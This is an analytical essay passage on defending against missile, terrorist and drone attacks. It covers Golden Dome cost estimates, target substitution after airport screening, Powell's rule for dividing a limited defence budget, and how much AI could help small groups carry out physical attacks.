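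An interceptor that covers a whole country avoids this problem, but it has to catch the missile earlier in its flight. The American "Golden Dome" plan, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the three to five minutes when their engines are burning. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 percent of it for the interceptors in space.

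According to reasoning quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to keep 20 close enough to shoot twice at each of ten missiles, because satellites in low orbit can't stay above one place. That is 390 for each one in position. Each satellite lasts about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Cheaper rockets would barely reduce the cost, because launches account for less than 5 percent of it.

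The space layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. If an enemy doubled the number of missiles it launched together, the defender would have to add thousands of satellites. The office expects that regional adversaries might respond by building more missiles, and that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have.

The Pentagon's own estimate is $185 billion over ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* reports that the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, attributes the budget office's higher figure to methods meant for defending limited areas, which produce huge totals when applied to a whole country. The budget office's David Mosher replied that his team could only price the system described in the president's order, because the Pentagon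 has kept its design secret. His team designed its system for a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest Russian or Chinese one.

The two estimates probably describe different systems. According to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the program's first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing weapons to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state, and newer technology would follow by 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* adds that Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026 and that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee doubts the program will get enough money.

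Guetlein expects AI and advanced computing to lower costs. AI could speed up the decision to fire, and faster launches would reduce the number of satellites needed, but the satellites would still orbit the Earth.

Whether an interception rate is good enough depends on the warhead. Israel failed to stop about one Iranian missile in seven in June 2025, and 28 civilians died in the strikes. Nuclear missiles getting through at that rate would destroy cities. Even a system that stopped 99 percent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would let ten through. Large nuclear arsenals are therefore the clearest physical case where an attacker needs only one success, and the main protection against them is still the threat of retaliation. Prepared testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) presented Golden Dome as a complement to that threat.

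### Where hijackers went after metal detectors

Terrorists have far fewer weapons than a state, so they depend more on finding an unprotected target. Airlines were such a target until January 1973, when American airports began screening every passenger. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without screening, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings of American planes from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

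Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what economists call target substitution, in which terrorists switch to other attacks when security measures make one kind harder. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which each type of attack can affect the others. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Fortifying United States embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of officials outside them.

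Metal detectors were introduced in 1973, but that February Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, also agreed to return or punish them. The agreement could explain some of the fall in hijackings, but it doesn't explain why other attacks rose.

Substitution reduces the value of a defense without eliminating it, because attackers who lose their first choice usually have to settle for one they like less. Suppose a hijacking would kill 100 people on average and the group's next-best plan would kill 30. Passenger screening that prevents the hijacking then saves 70 lives, rather than the 100 it appears to save if one counts only hijackings. The value of blocking a catastrophic attack depends on how much harm the next-best plan would do. Closing off one route to a pandemic achieves little if another is nearly as easy, but it prevents almost all the harm if the group has to turn to kidnapping.

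### Dividing a limited budget

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out how a defender should spend a limited budget when the attacker can see the defenses and will strike wherever it expects to gain most. The defender should first protect the target most attractive to the attacker, until it is no more attractive than the second most attractive. It should then protect both, keeping them equally attractive, add the third once they are no more attractive than it is, and continue until the money runs out.

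In a made-up example, a city has $8 million to spend on protecting targets. An attack on an unprotected target always succeeds, and every $1 million spent at a target cuts the chance of a successful attack there by ten percentage points.

| Target | Deaths if an attack succeeds | Expected deaths if the city splits the money evenly | Spending under Powell's rule | Expected deaths under Powell's rule |
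|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 1,000 | 733 | $6 million | 400 |
| Station | 500 | 367 | $2 million | 400 |
| Market | 200 | 147 | Nothing | 200 |

With an even split, the attacker chooses the stadium and kills 733 people on average. Under Powell's rule, the attacker can kill at most 400 on average. The market has no protection under this rule, but an attacker who wants to kill the most people still has no reason to choose it. The best plan therefore leaves some targets unprotected, which counts against the premise that defenders must protect everything.

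The reply is weaker if every target is equally valuable to the attacker. An attacker who wants to start an epidemic could do so in almost any large city, and Powell's rule then spreads the money evenly and thinly. His analysis also covers measures such as border security and intelligence, which protect every target at once. Suppose $1 million of intelligence work cuts the chance of success everywhere by five percentage points. If the defender of the three targets above spent all $8 million on intelligence, the attacker could expect to cause 600 deaths, compared with 400 if the defender guarded the targets separately. With ten equally valuable stadiums, the attacker could expect to cause 600 deaths if the defender spent the money on intelligence and 920 if the defender guarded each stadium separately.

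Both findings describe how determined attackers respond to a barrier, but such attackers are rare. If airport security had merely diverted a large pool of terrorists, unprotected trains, markets and festivals would be attacked constantly, and they are not. Substitution is therefore a good reason to doubt that any one barrier is enough, but it is poor evidence that attackers will exploit every gap.

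### What AI adds to physical attacks

AI could help a small group with guidance, labor and planning. Small drones usually need a radio link to a pilot, and defenders can jam it. Software that recognizes the target can finish the attack without the link. Ukraine's security service said some of its drones did something similar in the bomber attack, following a planned route after losing their signal. But better guidance can only raise the share of drones that hit, so if one in five hits today, perfect guidance would multiply the damage by five at most.

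Replacing pilots matters more for a small group, because an operation with over a hundred drones needed about as many operators in 2025, and software that coordinates the drones could let a few people run it. An AI model could also help choose routes, study a site's defenses and work out what to buy. These changes would let more groups carry out attacks the size of Ukraine's, and defenders can't count on the nine hours of warning that Israel had.

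AI doesn't supply the explosives or carry the drones to the target. If a group wanted to kill a million people with small drones that each carry 50 grams of explosive and kill one person half the time, it would need two million drones and 100 tonnes of explosive. At $500 per drone, that is $1 billion, and the group would still have to find somewhere to launch them. Russia could send over 200 Shaheds a day in October 2026 because it has an industry behind it, with factories so large that they are easy to find. The assembly buildings at one site grew by 340 hectares in a year, according to Harasym and colleagues.

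Defenders also use AI to guide interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning about swarms suggests that defenders might eventually have the advantage if both sides use very large numbers of drones. But this would not protect a stadium that has no interceptors. AI therefore probably makes attacks that kill dozens or hundreds of people more likely, without removing the limits on much larger attacks.

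### Whether a small group could cause a catastrophe

The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. Nineteen hijackers carried it out, and the official inquiry estimated its cost at $400,000 to $500,000. Killing a million people would take more than 300 such attacks. Later attacks by small groups killed far fewer people. The Madrid train bombings of 2004 killed about 190, and the Mumbai attacks of 2008 killed 166.

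The September 11 hijackers killed so many people because they used energy already present in the fuel and speed of the planes and the height of the towers. Industrial accidents suggest how many people this method could kill. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. The failure of the Banqiao dam and others in China in 1975 killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates that include the famine and disease afterwards exceed 150,000. Sabotage of this kind could be far worse than any terrorist attack so far, but it would depend on a few unusually dangerous sites, which a defender following Powell's rule would spend money on first.

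The electricity grid could be a more dangerous target, because many other systems depend on it. In 2013 gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California, but engineers rerouted the power and avoided a major blackout. The next year the Wall Street Journal reported on a federal analysis which found that losing nine critical substations, out of about 55,000, on a hot day could black out most of the country. An attacker would have to identify the right nine and disable them together, and many people would die only if the power stayed off for weeks. But small drones would make simultaneous attacks easier, so this is the most plausible way for a small group to cause a physical catastrophe directly. For defenders, guarding a few dozen sites and storing spare transformers is much cheaper than guarding all 55,000.

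A small attack can also cause a catastrophe through other people's reactions. In June 1914, one of a handful of young conspirators shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. The war that followed killed more than 15 million people, though governments made the decisions that started it, and historians disagree about whether it would have happened anyway. The closest modern equivalent might be a group that uses smuggled drones to attack a nuclear power's bombers and leaves that country to guess who sent them. Guarding more airfields would only slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophic reaction. Being able to identify the attacker reliably, and having leaders who wait for that identification, could reduce it much more.
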